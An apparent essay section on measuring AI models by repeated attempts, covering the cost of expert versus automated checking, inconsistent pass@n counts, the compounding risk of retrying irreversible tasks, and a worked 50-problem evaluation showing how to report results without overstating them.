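Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and an expert charges $20 to check it. At a success rate of 50%, a good completion costs about $40. At 2%, it costs about $1,000, nearly all of it for the expert. If a computer can check each attempt for a cent, a good completion at 2% costs only $5.50. A low success rate may therefore be good enough for writing a program that has thorough tests, but useless for legal advice that an expert has to check.

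The number of attempts is a poor guide to cost because developers count attempts differently. Some count every call to a model, while others count a run with thousands of calls as one attempt. In a discussion among users of the proof checker Lean, Rute (2026) gives the example of Hilbert and AlephProver, two systems that write formal proofs. They work in similar ways and are both expensive, but a public leaderboard lists them with vastly different values of *n* in pass@*n*. Comparing systems by money or tokens would avoid this problem.

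### Tasks that nobody can reset

Every result so far comes from tasks that an evaluator can restart. METR gives the agent a fresh copy of the task for each run, and a model that fails to prove a theorem can try the same theorem again. But an agent that emails a customer or deletes a file can't always try again, and when it can, its earlier attempt has changed the situation.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, does irreversible harm with probability *h*, and otherwise fails without consequences. Someone who keeps trying until one or the other happens will end with a success with probability

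*p* / (*p* + *h*)

With *p* at 30% and *h* at 2%, the chance of succeeding before causing harm is 94%. If *p* is only 2%, that chance falls to 50%, so retrying until success turns a small risk of harm on each attempt into an even chance of harm overall. Pass@*k* would still approach 100% in both cases as *k* grows, because it measures only whether any attempt succeeds, regardless of what happened before.

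For a series of different jobs that nobody can undo, the right measure is the chance that all of them succeed. At a success rate of 90%, at least one of eight jobs goes wrong 57% of the time. But people can often repeat the preparation. A lawyer can read a hundred drafts of a letter and send one, and an engineer can test a hundred repairs on a copy of a database before touching the original. Selection then works as usual, as long as the test on the copy reliably predicts what will happen in reality.

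### A worked case

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 engineering problems with numerical answers. The evaluator fixes the prompt, the temperature (0.8) and the number of completions per problem (200) in advance, and uses an answer key to determine which completions are correct. For each problem, a selector returns the most common of the 200 answers without using the key.

| Problems | Correct completions for each, out of 200 | At least one of 8 is correct | All 8 are correct | Problems where the vote is correct |
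|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 180 | nearly 100% | 42% | 15 |
| 15 | 60 | 95% | nearly 0% | 12 |
| 10 | 4 | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All 50 | 73 on average | 61% | 13% | 27 |

Of the 10,000 completions, 3,640 are correct, so the success rate on one attempt is 36%. If the 50 problems represent a wider class, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, because problems differ so much from one another. Treating the completions as 10,000 separate tests would wrongly give a margin of only one point.

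The model gives the right answer to 40 problems at least once. For ten of these, it is right in only 4 of 200 attempts per problem, so the evaluator checks for luck by grading the completions against the answer keys to other problems. About one in a thousand matches. At that rate, luck would produce about two correct answers among the 2,000 completions for these ten problems, but the model produced 40. An engineer reads those 40 completions and finds sound reasoning for eight of the ten problems. The evaluator drops the other two and counts 38 problems that the model can solve.

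The model is far from reliable, since eight attempts in a row are all correct only 13% of the time, and only 42% of the time on the easiest 15 problems. A user who knows no engineering can still take the vote, which gives the right answer to 27 problems but requires 200 completions for each. The model may still have the skill to solve the ten problems with no successes. Its success rate on each could be as high as about 1.5% with this prompt, and the evaluator hasn't tried another prompt or any training. Comparing the model with a rival would require testing the rival on the same problems.

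A fair summary would be: "On 50 engineering problems, with one fixed prompt, the model was right in 36% of single attempts. In 200 attempts per problem, it found a soundly reasoned answer to 38 of them, and a majority vote returned the right answer to 27." A headline that the model "solves 80% of engineering problems" would be wrong, even though it found the right answer to 40 of the 50.
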